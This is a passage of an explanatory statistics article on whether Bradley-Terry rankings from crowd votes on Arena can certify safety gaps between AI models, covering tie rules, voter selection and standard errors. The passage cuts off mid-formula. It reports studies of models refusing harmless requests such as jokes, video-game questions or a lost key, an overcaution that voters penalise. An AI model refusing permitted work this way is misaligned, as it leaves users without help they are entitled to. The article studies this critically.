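# Can Bradley-Terry rankings from crowd votes certify safety differences between AI models?

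## How crowd votes become a model ranking

A crowd-voted leaderboard ranks AI language models by asking members of the public which of two answers they prefer. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method, turns the votes into one score per AI model, and the leaderboard ranks the models by score.

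People mostly read these scores as a measure of general quality. They can also calculate scores from any subset of votes, including votes on prompts about weapons, fraud or self-harm, and then claim, for example, that "model A scores 25 points above model B on harmlessness". Anyone acting on that claim needs to know what a point means and how much the difference could vary by chance.

### One vote

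*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the voting procedure. The site sets no questions, so users can enter whatever they like. Two randomly drawn models answer side by side. The user can vote at once or keep chatting with both until one looks better, and anyone who cannot choose can select "tie" or "both are bad". There is no grading rubric, because the platform's developers thought a consistent one would be hard to set across so many people. Voters judge only which answer is better, by whatever standard comes to mind.

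The site shows the models' names after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking, and the site draws a new pair after each vote.

Arena excludes some votes from its ranking. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), a public log of changes to the site, describes the filters. One discards surplus copies of very common prompts, which removes about 10% of submitted votes. Another removes conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4% of votes. A third, added in September 2025, drops users whose voting patterns look statistically anomalous. Since March 2026, the site has also converted 10% of ordinary one-model chats into two-model battles, and since May it has counted the clear choices users make in them.

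Each vote is reduced to a record of which two models appeared and which one won. The simplest way to handle a tie is to give each model half a win. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question the usual assumption that a draw means the two models are equally able. The worked examples below leave ties out.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The word "model" has two senses here. The Bradley-Terry model is a formula, and the things it ranks are AI models. It gives each AI model i a score s_i and sets the probability that i beats j at

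P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))).

If the scores are equal, the exponent is zero and the probability that i beats j is one half. As s_i rises further above s_j, the probability approaches 1. Rearranging the formula shows that the odds that i beats j, meaning the probability of a win divided by the probability of a loss, equal exp(s_i − s_j). The logarithm of the odds is therefore the gap between the two scores, s_i − s_j.

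Only the differences between scores have meaning. Adding 5 to every score leaves each difference s_i − s_j unchanged, along with every predicted win rate, so votes cannot be used to distinguish the new scores from the old ones. Analysts therefore fix the zero by convention. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, list the two usual choices: set one reference model's score to zero, or make all the scores sum to zero. This matters for safety because the scores would not change if every model on a leaderboard became more dangerous in a way that left the win rates the same.

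The platform calculates the scores with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each vote becomes a row of numbers, with +1 in the column of the first model, −1 in the column of the second and 0 everywhere else, paired with a record of which model won. The regression finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. In the basic version, where every vote has equal weight, these scores make each model's expected number of wins, over the matchups it played, equal to the number it won.

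If model A wins 60 of 100 votes against model C, the score gap between them is the log of the odds, ln(60/40), or 0.405. If B wins 55 of 100 votes against C, the gap is ln(55/45), or 0.201. Even if nobody has compared A with B, the fit uses their votes against C to place A above B by 0.405 − 0.201 = 0.204, and predicts that A would win about 55% of votes between them.

Among 60 AI models there are 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 possible pairs, and the Bradley-Terry model describes all their win rates with only 59 free numbers. This relies on the assumption that one score per AI model is enough to determine the win rates. Fang and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as a clear case where the assumption fails, because each option beats one of the others and loses to the third, a pattern that no list of scores can reproduce.

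### Points and win rates

Leaderboards print larger numbers than 0.204. Arena multiplies its fitted coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000, which puts them in the range of chess ratings, and calls this a "purely cosmetic transformation". On the chess convention the coefficients are base-10 logarithms, so one unit of ordinary (natural) log-odds is worth 400/ln 10, or about 173.7 points. In points the formula becomes

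P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

| Gap in points | Gap in log-odds | Predicted win rate of the higher model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.058 | 51.4% |
| 25 | 0.144 | 53.6% |
| 50 | 0.288 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 0.576 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 1.151 | 76.0% |

The gaps between leading models are small on this scale. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. A seven-point lead gives a predicted win rate of 51.0%. Even the fifteenth model, at 1,493, has a predicted win rate of about 45% against the first.

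### Where the method came from

The formula now used to rank AI models dates from 1929, when the mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced it and called the scores *Spielstärken*, "playing strengths". Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952 for paired comparisons, and it spread through psychology, the study of voting and sports statistics.

Chatbot Arena began collecting votes in April 2023. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, says it began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a business with $100 million in annualised revenue. The site first used Elo, the chess system that adjusts both players' ratings after each game. Its researchers later switched to Bradley-Terry scores, which suit statistical estimation better.

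By January 2024 the platform had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on about 50 models. Two months later LMSYS (2024), the group then running it, reported over 800,000 votes on more than 90 models. The text leaderboard of November 2026 ranks 427 models using 9,241,799 votes. Arena (2026) reports more than 82 million votes across all its products, which also cover images, video and code.

### Uncertainty, and leaderboards within the leaderboard

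If the same public cast a fresh set of votes on the same models, the fitted gap between A and B would come out a little different. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimated gap over many such hypothetical repetitions, or roughly how much the estimate tends to vary by chance alone.

A 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above. If the standard error is right, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way contain the true value. When the interval for the gap between two models' scores includes zero, the votes are compatible with either model being ahead.

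A category leaderboard applies the same fit to a subset of the votes. Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights*, from October 2024, explains how the platform chose these subsets at the time. A simple rule selected prompts for well-defined categories such as long queries. For vaguer categories, a language model classified each prompt using a checklist. When Arena built its creative writing category, it compared its labelling model with a reference set that another model had labelled. The labelling model found 96.6% of the creative prompts in that set, but only 66.7% of the prompts it marked as creative were creative according to the reference labels. A safety category labelled the same way could contain a similar share of unrelated prompts, which would pull the scores towards whatever people prefer in ordinary conversation.

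The number of votes varies greatly between categories. The largest have millions, such as Arena's (2026) software and IT category, which had 3,086,586 in November 2026. One small category on LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) had 52,096 votes spread over 178 models. Its top model scored 1,503, plus or minus 47, from 179 votes, and another model had 121 votes. The top model's interval is wider than the gap between first and fifteenth place on the main leaderboard.

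### Which safety categories exist

Arena publishes no text category that ranks models by votes on harmlessness or refusal. The closest category it has had, called "Exclude Refusal" in the 2024 definitions, drops every battle in which at least one model refused to respond. It finds refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I can't assist". The filter shows how models rank when neither model refuses, but it removes every comparison between a refusal and an answer, which a safety analyst would most want to see.

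Arena's changelog lists no new category for harmful requests between July 2025 and October 2026. In that period Arena added one category for expert-level prompts and eight for occupations, including medicine and healthcare, and legal and government work. It also introduced an Alignment Index in October 2026, but computes it from failures in recorded agent sessions, not from preference votes on harmlessness. Scale AI's rival vote-based leaderboard has no safety classifier either. It sorts prompts by task type, topic and difficulty, and users by education, according to the 2025 *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

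So a claim about a "harmlessness score" from crowd votes has to come from someone who selected the relevant votes independently. This is not hard, because Arena releases a portion of its data, including prompts, pairings and outcomes, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* package contains the code behind the public leaderboards. A developer, an auditor or a journalist could label the prompts that concern harm, keep only the votes on those prompts and run the standard Bradley-Terry fit.

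Votes on unsafe requests would probably be a small share of the total. In the platform's early data, an automatic moderation tool flagged 3% of user requests as unsafe. At that rate, a public release of 100,000 votes, about the size the researchers planned in 2024, would include about 3,000 votes on flagged requests. Arena's full set of nine million text votes would include more than 270,000 if that share still held.

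### The claim to be judged

In a hypothetical safety subset of 2,000 votes over 60 models, the fit puts model A 25 points above model B. By the formula, A should win 53.6% of votes against B.

The slice has 2,000 votes spread across 1,770 pairs, so the average pair has met about 1.1 times, far short of 1,000, and A and B may never have met. Nearly all the evidence for the 25-point gap must therefore come from comparisons with other models, as it did with C in the earlier example. Each model appears in about 67 votes on average, while Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a new model goes on the leaderboard.

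A developer might still want to publish the result as a finding that A ranks above B on safety. Certifying an ordering means reporting it with a procedure whose chance of reporting any false ordering is at most a stated level, such as 5%. If that procedure ran on many fresh sets of votes and produced a list of orderings each time ("A above B", "C above F" and so on), at least 95% of the lists would have to contain no false orderings. The procedure may leave pairs out, and omitting A and B is neither an error nor evidence that the two are equal.

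To meet that standard, the 25-point lead must have a small enough standard error, and the theory behind that standard error must hold for so few votes, spread so unevenly. One score per model must also describe the voters' choices tolerably well, and the votes must be nearly independent. Even then, the certificate would cover only the order of the models' Bradley-Terry scores, which reflect what voters preferred on prompts about harm. Whether the preferred model is also safer depends on what those voters were rewarding.

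## Define what a safety gap in votes would mean

The hypothetical 25-point lead comes from a safety slice, which is the set of votes whose prompts or answers are labeled for harm or refusal. Nobody asked these voters which answer was safer, and the Bradley-Terry fit treats each choice the same way whatever the voter's reason.

### Three things a win could mean

Suppose a user writes, "My flatmate keeps her filing cabinet locked. How do I open it before she gets home?" One model says it can't help, and the other gives working instructions for picking the lock. The table shows which answer should win under three meanings of a win, both for this request and for one from a user who has lost the key to their own cabinet.

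| Meaning of a win | Flatmate's cabinet | User's own cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Preference: the voter liked the answer more | Instructions | Instructions |
| Harm: the answer contains less that someone could misuse | Refusal | Refusal |
| Appropriateness: the model was right to refuse, or right to answer | Refusal | Instructions |

Arena's voters supply preferences. A user who wants to get into the flatmate's cabinet will probably vote for the instructions.

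If a win means less harm, a model that refuses everyone, including people who have lost a key, gets the best possible score. Appropriateness is closer to what most people want from a safe assistant, but it is the hardest meaning to recover from a vote because it can depend on facts about the user that neither the models nor a later analyst can see.

### How voters treat refusals

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, measured how much refusing hurts a model's results in Chatbot Arena. Of the 57,477 battles in the data, Pasch kept the 49,938 that consisted of a single prompt and two answers.

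Pasch sorted each answer into one of five classes. In an ethical refusal, the model declines for legal, moral or safety reasons. In a technical refusal, it declines because it lacks the information or the ability. In ethical and technical disclaimers, the model mentions the same kinds of limit but still attempts the task. All other answers count as ordinary. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which was correct on 88% of held-out answers.

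| Type of answer | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Some of these battles were between two refusals. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time, technical refusals 13%, and ethical disclaimers 27%, so voters seem to mind a warning far less than a refusal.

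The penalty for refusing depends on the request. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the prompts behind 796 of the ethical refusals as potentially harmful. Refusals won 11% of battles on flagged prompts and 7% on the rest. They did comparatively well on prompts about illicit activity, winning 15%, losing 34% and tying 51%. But refusals lost more often than they won in every category of flagged prompt.

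People also dislike refusals in experiments outside the arena. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were less satisfied with refusals than with hallucinations (made-up answers). When refusals were infrequent, explaining the refusal raised average satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people judge 3,840 query-response pairs. Giving general information without actionable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

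The same experiment raises a problem with measuring appropriateness by asking people about it. Participants rated how ethically appropriate each response was, but their ratings depended far more on how the model replied than on whether the user meant harm. *Let Them Down Easy!* reports a regression in which response strategy explained about 22% of the variation in the ratings and user intent explained 0.04%.

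Pasch's penalties may not carry over exactly to current models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorted refusals by the reason given and found that 70% appealed to ethics and 23% gave no reason. Three older models, including GPT-4o, mostly refused without giving a reason, while Claude Opus 4.6 cited ethics in 92% of its refusals. Pasch's data suggest that this change could either shrink or increase the penalties, since longer ethical refusals won more often than short ones, but ethical refusals as a group did worse than technical ones.

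### What refusals do to the score

Take two models that are equally good except that B refuses one in five of the harmful requests in the slice, while A answers them all. Count each tie as half a win. On flagged prompts, Pasch's ethical refusals then earned 11 + 45/2 = 33.5 wins per 100 battles. If B takes half the wins on everything else, its overall share is

0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 46.7%,

which puts it about 23 points below A. That is nearly the whole of the 25-point lead in the claim, and the model with the higher "harmlessness" score is the one that helps with more harmful requests. The real penalty would probably be larger, since the 33.5 includes battles in which both models refused.

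If the requests B refuses only look harmful, like the one about the lost key, B still loses votes and deserves to. So a positive gap on a safety slice can mean that A gives more dangerous help or that A makes fewer pointless refusals, and an analyst can't tell which from the score alone.

Language models penalize ethical refusals less than human voters do. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, gave the same pairs of answers to GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B and asked each to pick the better one or call a tie. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama, compared with 8% with human voters.

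Part of that rise comes from the judges calling fewer ties. GPT-4o tied 19% of these battles where people tied 41%, and the share that refusals lost hardly moved (50% against 51%). Wins per loss make a fairer comparison:

| Type of refusal | Human voters | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Technical | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

If each ratio came from a single matchup, an ethical refusal would trail by about 320 points with human voters and about 80 with GPT-4o. Two models that refuse at different rates could therefore swap ranks when the judge changes. Pasch calls the difference a "moderation bias" but does not say whether the human voters or the model judges are right.

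### Asking raters about harm

Some developers have asked raters about harm directly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. For harmlessness, paid workers tried to provoke the models into bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and at each step chose the more harmful of two responses. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "harmful" meant, and gathered about 44,000 of these comparisons for training.

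To rank the finished models, workers chatted with two at once, and their preferences were converted into Elo scores on the same 400-point scale that Arena uses. Models trained only to be helpful were much easier to provoke than models trained on judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness.

The raters' judgements were noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with them on roughly 63% of about 320 test examples, which covered both helpfulness and harm. Random guessing would give 50% agreement.

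Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (2022) repeated the exercise with a changed instruction. Workers still had to choose the more harmless response, but if both were harmless, they were told to prefer one that engaged with the question over one that dodged it. The 8,135 harmlessness comparisons covered 24 snapshots of models at different stages of training.

The gap between the helpful-only model and the helpful-and-harmless model was much smaller than before. The researchers attributed this to the new instruction, which penalised the second model's canned refusals. They had also changed worker suppliers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instruction.

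In the new data, the harmlessness score of the helpful-and-harmless model fell during the later stages of training, but the model became steadily less harmful by a separate measure. For this measure, the researchers trained another model to predict how harmful workers would rate a whole conversation on a scale from 0 to 4, and applied it to responses to 64 hand-picked prompts. They suspected that the helpful-and-harmless model had also grown more evasive, which made it lose comparisons without making it more dangerous.

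*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) found the same disagreement between the two measures when comparing different models. Models trained on a broad principle about the good of humanity looked more harmless than an earlier model on the absolute scale, but not in the head-to-head scores. Workers again had instructions to penalize evasion.

Small gaps are still hard to detect with direct questions. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compared a model trained on principles drawn from public input with one trained on a standard set. With 500 comparisons for each pair of models, the standard model led by 22 points on harmlessness, a difference the paper calls "only just statistically significant". In the hypothetical slice, a lead of similar size is based on about one vote per pair.

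Asking judges about harm may bring human and machine ratings closer together. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), a model trained for safety beat its starting point on harmlessness by 238 points with human raters and 268 with GPT-4. On helpfulness, the margins differed much more, at 364 points with human raters and 245 with GPT-4. This is only one model against a weak baseline, but it hints that some of the disagreement Pasch found arose because no one told the judges what to look for.

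### When the conversation gives people nothing to judge

To answer a question about safety, people also need a conversation in which safety comes up. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) asked such a question in HUMAINE, a study reported in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They work at Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, and paid 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to compare 28 models. They recruited similar numbers from 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics.

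Participants picked their own topic and exchanged at least three messages with two anonymous models. They then said which was better, or called a tie, on five questions:

- task performance and reasoning
- communication style
- how smoothly the conversation adapted
- trust, ethics and safety
- the overall winner

Participants called a tie 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner, but 65% of the time when judging trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that either the models may have become similarly safe, or open-ended chats may rarely reveal the differences between them. The conversation topics favour the second explanation, because almost three quarters of the conversations were requests for information, and common subjects included health, sport and cooking.

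The study produced 119,890 judgements, or about 24,000 on each question. At a 65% tie rate, only about 8,400 of the judgements on trust, ethics and safety have a winner, or about 22 for each of the 378 possible pairs of models. Even these judgements may not concern harm, because the question also covered reliability and transparency.

The rankings also differed between questions. One Mistral model came second for smooth conversation and twelfth for trust, ethics and safety, so a high rank on one question doesn't guarantee a high rank on the other.

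### What to do with ties

With that many ties, the rule for handling them can matter more than the votes. If A wins 20 votes against B, loses 15 and ties 65, four common rules give three different gaps.

| Rule | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| Drop the ties | 50 |
| Davidson model | 50 |
| Rao-Kupper model | 30 |
| Count each tie as half a win | 17 |

Dropping ties leaves 20 wins to 15, a gap of 400 × log10(20/15) = 50 points. Counting each tie as half a win for each model changes the record to 52.5 against 47.5 and shrinks the gap to 17 points. Dropping ties is still common practice. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), for example, uses 137,293 decisive votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government.

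The other two rules give ties a probability of their own. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, set out both. In the Rao-Kupper model of 1967, voters call a tie when the difference they perceive falls below a threshold. The chance of a win becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + ν exp(−(s_i − s_j))),

where ν is at least 1 and grows with the threshold. Wins and losses both become rarer as ν rises. Solving for the 20–15–65 record gives ν of about 4.8 and a gap of 30 points.

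Davidson's 1970 model keeps the ratio of wins to losses at exp(s_i − s_j), as in the basic Bradley-Terry model, and adds ties, weighted at ν times the geometric mean of the win and loss weights. For a single pair, this gives the same score gap as dropping the ties. When many pairs share one ν, ties do affect the scores. The model gives ties a higher probability between evenly matched opponents, so when two opponents tie unusually often, their scores move closer together.

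Petrova and colleagues used a version of Davidson's model with a different scale, in which a win has weight exp(η) and a loss has weight exp(−η), where η is the difference in skill. The log-odds of a win over a loss are therefore 2η, so converting their skill differences at the usual 173.7 points per unit gives half the gap.

One tie setting for all pairs fits Arena's votes badly. Ameli and colleagues found that both models made errors above 10% when fitted to ties. Their factored tie model gives each pair its own setting,

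η_ij = g_i · φ_j + g_j · φ_i,

where η_ij is the logarithm of that pair's ν. The fit learns a short list of numbers g for each AI model, while the lists φ are fixed in advance. This needs far fewer parameters than a free setting for every pair, and it reduced the error on ties by two orders of magnitude.

The choice between a shared and a factored tie setting is likely to matter for votes on safety prompts, where two cautious models may tie often simply because both refuse. A shared setting treats those ties as evidence that the two models have similar scores, while a factored one can attribute them to that pair's tendency to tie.

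Arena's voters can choose "both are bad". If an analyst records that vote as half a win for each model, two dangerous answers leave the same record as two excellent answers that tied, and no rule for handling ties can recover the difference.

### Who votes, and on which prompts

Arena's voters are self-selected, and those in a safety slice have selected themselves twice, by visiting the site and by typing a prompt that a filter labels as harmful. Someone who sends a harmful request in earnest has a reason to vote for the model that grants it. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) account for this self-selection in LMArena data by modelling both the decision to send a risky prompt and the choice between answers.

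Recruiting paid raters also introduces selection problems. In a survey by Bai and colleagues, 94 of 115 general workers described themselves as white and two were over 65.

In the HUMAINE data, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. These figures are for overall preference. Groups might disagree more or less about harm, and a question with 65% ties provides little evidence of which.

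A moderate disagreement between groups of voters could create a 25-point gap. Suppose younger voters pick A over B 60% of the time and older voters pick B 60% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the gap is zero. If 70% of the voters are young and each group's preferences stay the same, A wins 54% of the votes and leads by 28 points.

Filters determine which harmful prompts reach the slice. Pasch's data contained no prompts from the moderation tool's category for sexual content involving minors. Pasch also dropped longer conversations, partly because they might include attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. This makes single votes easier to interpret but removes the cases that test safeguards most. If a platform blocks flagged prompts or leaves them out of its public data, an outside analyst can't rank models on how they handle those prompts.

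The labels contain errors, and the tools that produce them disagree. Fasching and Lelkes ran the same hate speech through seven moderation systems in *Model-Dependent Moderation* and found that the results depended heavily on the system. In an example from the Annenberg School for Communication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation tool treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence praising the group it targets, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment.

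Labelling errors distort the results most when harmful prompts are rare. Suppose 3% of prompts are harmful, and a labeller catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the rest. It flags 2.7% of all prompts correctly and 4.85% wrongly, so only 36% of the flagged prompts are harmful. If model A wins 40% of votes on the harmful prompts and 60% on the others, it wins about 53% of votes on the flagged prompts. A appears to lead by about 20 rating points, although it trails by about 70 on the harmful prompts.

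Selecting votes by the models' answers causes a different problem. If a slice contains only battles in which at least one model refused, a model that never refuses appears there only when its opponent refused. Because voters usually prefer an answer to a refusal, that model will win most of the battles that don't end in a tie, even if its answers are terrible.

### What the votes are good for

A considerable strength of crowd votes is that the prompts come from people who wanted something. Pasch found that 70% of ethical refusals were responses to prompts the moderation tool had not flagged, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. A benchmark made of scripted dangerous requests would miss these refusals.

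Users also keep writing new prompts, so a developer can't prepare a model for a fixed list of questions, and the votes cover new models and uses as they appear. Votes can't reveal a failure that no user provoked, but they reveal everyday overcaution well.

There is also some evidence that voters consider whether a refusal is appropriate. With ties left out, the ethical refusals in Pasch's data trail by about 360 points on unflagged prompts and about 240 on flagged ones. Voters penalize refusals on both kinds of prompt, but noticeably less where the model had a better reason to refuse.

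An analyst can use this by splitting the slice into prompts that human reviewers judge harmless and prompts they judge dangerous. On the harmless prompts, a win over a refusal is reasonable evidence that the winner is less overcautious, but on the dangerous ones it more likely means that the winner gave help it should have withheld. A single harmlessness score combines both kinds of win, so anyone publishing the 25-point lead should report a separate gap for each group, along with how often each model refused in it.

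## Compute the standard error of a gap

Judging the hypothetical 25-point lead requires its standard error. The calculation starts with the information one vote gives about the gap between two models, then adds up that information over every chain of votes that connects them.

### The information in one vote

Write d for the gap s_i − s_j in log-odds, and p for 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), the probability that model i wins. Record a vote as y = 1 if i wins and y = 0 if j wins. The log-likelihood of the vote is the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gave to the actual result:

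ℓ(d) = y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

The fit finds the scores that maximize the sum of these terms. The first derivative of ℓ with respect to d is y − p, the difference between the result and the prediction. The second derivative is −p(1 − p), and its size measures how sharply the curve bends. The more sharply the summed curve bends at its peak, the narrower the range of gaps that fit the votes well. Statisticians call the expected size of the bend the Fisher information, which is p(1 − p) for one vote.

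Information from independent votes adds up. With n direct votes between two models and no other data, the variance of the estimated gap is approximately

1 / (n p(1 − p)).

In an even matchup, p(1 − p) is 1/4, so the variance of the estimated gap is 4/n and its standard error is 2/√n in log-odds. One unit of log-odds is 173.7 points, so the standard error is 347/√n points. With 100 votes, the standard error is 35 points and the 95% interval is ±68 points, which narrows to ±14 points with 2,500 votes.

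In the earlier example, A won 60 of 100 votes against C, a gap of 70 points. Here p(1 − p) is 0.24, so the standard error is about 35 points and the interval runs from 1 to 140 points. These votes only just show that A is ahead.

### Votes that pass through other models

Most pairs of models in a safety slice have few direct votes, so the calculation has to use the whole comparison graph, in which each model is a node and each edge is weighted by the number of votes between its two models. The information on an edge is its vote count times that pair's p(1 − p).

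Suppose A and B have each met C in 100 near-even votes but have never met each other. Both edges carry 100 × 1/4 = 25 units of information. The information about all three scores together fits in a square table, the weighted Laplacian of the graph:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 0 | −25 |
| B | 0 | 25 | −25 |
| C | −25 | −25 | 50 |

Each model's diagonal entry is the total information on its edges. Each off-diagonal entry is minus the information on the edge between the two models. Every row sums to zero because adding the same number to all the scores doesn't change the probability of any vote.

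To find the variance of the gap between A and B, look for three numbers v_A, v_B and v_C that give 1 when multiplied by A's row, −1 for B's row and 0 for C's row. The first two rows require

25(v_A − v_C) = 1 and 25(v_B − v_C) = −1.

So v_A is 0.04 above v_C, v_B is 0.04 below it, and v_A − v_B = 0.08. That difference is the variance of the gap. Its square root is 0.283, or 49 points. For any connected graph with Laplacian L, the same recipe is

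Var(s_i − s_j) = (e_i − e_j)ᵀ L⁺ (e_i − e_j),

where e_i is a column with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, and L⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which does the job of an inverse for columns that sum to zero.

The same equations describe water flowing through pipes that join each pair of models, with wider pipes for edges that carry more information. If we pump one litre a second in at A and out at B, then v_A, v_B and v_C are the pressures at the three models, and the variance is the pressure difference between A and B. In an electrical circuit, the pipes are wires, the flow is current and the pressure is voltage. The variance is then the voltage difference needed to drive one unit of current from A to B, which is called the effective resistance between them.

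Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove that an estimated gap is approximately normal with variance equal to the effective resistance, provided the votes connect the models well enough. Their result also lets analysts replace the unknown true win rates in the formula with the fitted ones. According to Fang and colleagues, treating the Fisher information as a Laplacian helped researchers prove such results for fixed graphs with uneven numbers of comparisons. Early work concentrated on graphs where every pair had met or was equally likely to meet.

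Two rules for combining resistances are enough for most hand calculations.

- **Links in a chain:** resistances add. The error in A's gap over C is independent of the error in C's gap over B, so the variances add: 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.
- **Separate routes between the same two models:** conductances add, where conductance is 1 divided by resistance. Each route gives an independent estimate of the gap, and the best weighted average of the estimates has the sum of their information.

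Adding 50 direct votes between A and B to the example contributes 12.5 units of information. The route through C also contributes 1/0.08 = 12.5, so the total is 25, the variance is 0.04 and the standard error falls from 49 points to 35. The 200 votes involving C therefore give as much information about the gap as the 50 direct votes, and the fit weights the two routes equally when estimating it.

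Having too few votes between two groups of models can limit the precision of a whole leaderboard. Suppose an analyst merges votes from two safety projects that tested different models, and only 20 votes compare a model in one group with a model in the other. Those 20 votes carry at most 20/4 = 5 units of information, so the variance of any gap across the groups is at least 1/5 = 0.2. The standard error is therefore at least 78 points, and the interval is at least ±152 points. Unlimited votes within each group would reduce the resistance there to zero but would not lower these limits.

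Extra votes anywhere in the network can help, though. Han and colleagues include a proof of Rayleigh's monotonicity principle, which implies that adding votes never raises the effective resistance between any two models. Arena relies on the same property when its ranking uses battles with unlisted models to reduce the variance of the listed models' scores. The ranking already used those battles before August 2025, when Arena began to include them in its published vote totals. Deleting retired models from a safety slice may remove the links that connect the remaining ones.

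### The standard error of the 25-point lead

Spreading the slice's 2,000 votes evenly over the 1,770 pairs of 60 models gives each pair 1.13 votes. If the matchups are near even, each pair's votes carry c = 0.2825 units of information.

There is one direct edge between A and B, with conductance c. There are also 58 routes through one other model, each with two links and therefore a conductance of c/2. By symmetry, the other 58 models all sit at the same voltage, so no current flows between them and longer routes add nothing. The total conductance is

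c + 58 × c/2 = 30c = 8.47.

The variance is 1/8.47 = 0.118 and the standard error is 60 points. The 95% interval is 25 ± 117, from −92 to 142 points, which corresponds to a win rate for A against B of 37% to 69%. The votes are compatible with A being clearly worse than B, about equal, or far better, so the 25-point lead doesn't establish which model is better.

The direct edge carries c/(30c), or one thirtieth, of the current, so direct votes between A and B have about 3% of the weight in estimating their gap. Comparisons of A and B with the other 58 models have the remaining 97%.

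For N near-even votes spread evenly over K models, the calculation simplifies to

standard error ≈ 347 × √((K − 1)/N) points.

When some models have more votes than others, a rougher rule uses only the number of votes each model has in total:

standard error ≈ 347 × √(1/n_A + 1/n_B) points.

With 67 votes for each model, this approximation also gives 60 points. Han and colleagues prove bounds that support it in well-connected graphs where no pair meets more than once. The approximation fails badly for the two groups joined by 20 votes because it ignores which opponents each model faced.

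The formulas also show how many votes it would take to support the claim. For the interval around an estimated 25-point lead to exclude zero, the standard error must fall below about 12.8 points. That takes roughly 44,000 votes spread over all 60 models, but only about 740 direct votes between A and B. If the true gap is exactly 25 points, 740 direct votes give about an even chance of an interval that excludes zero, and about 1,500 raise that chance to 80%. A developer interested in one pair would do far better to commission a direct comparison than to wait for a general leaderboard to collect enough votes.

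Even Arena's full text data might not be enough. If unsafe requests kept their early share of 3%, they would account for about 270,000 of its nine million votes. With those votes spread evenly over the leaderboard's 427 models, a typical gap would have an interval of ±27 points.

### Why lopsided matchups carry less information

These calculations use near-even matchups, where each vote is most informative. When one model almost always wins, another win does little to distinguish a true lead of 400 points from one of 450.

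A small change in the gap changes the expected win rate in proportion to p(1 − p). Raising the gap by 10 points adds 1.4 percentage points to the win rate in an even matchup, but only 0.5 when the stronger model wins 90% of the time. Each vote also varies less in a lopsided matchup, but not by enough to offset this, so the same number of votes gives a less precise estimate of the gap.

| Win rate of the stronger model | Gap in points | Information per vote | Standard error from 100 direct votes | Votes needed to match 100 even ones |
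|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.250 | 35 | 100 |
| 64% | 100 | 0.230 | 36 | 109 |
| 76% | 200 | 0.182 | 41 | 137 |
| 90% | 382 | 0.090 | 58 | 278 |
| 99% | 798 | 0.010 | 175 | 2,525 |

The near-even formula is therefore accurate enough among leading models, which are usually within 100 points of each other. It understates the standard error for a model that refuses most requests. The ethical refusals in Pasch's data won 0.16 battles for every one they lost, and at that rate each decisive vote carries about half the information of a vote in an even matchup.

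Lopsided votes can still establish which model is ahead. A 90–10 result puts the winner 382 points ahead with a standard error of 58, so the order is hardly in doubt, though the size of the lead is imprecise. But two strong models are hard to separate by comparing each with the same very weak model. The platform described in *Chatbot Arena* instead concentrated its early votes on pairs with similar performance.

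### Gaps need the covariance of the two scores

Leaderboards usually print an interval for each model's score. It is tempting to get the variance of a gap by adding the two scores' variances, but the correct formula has a third term:

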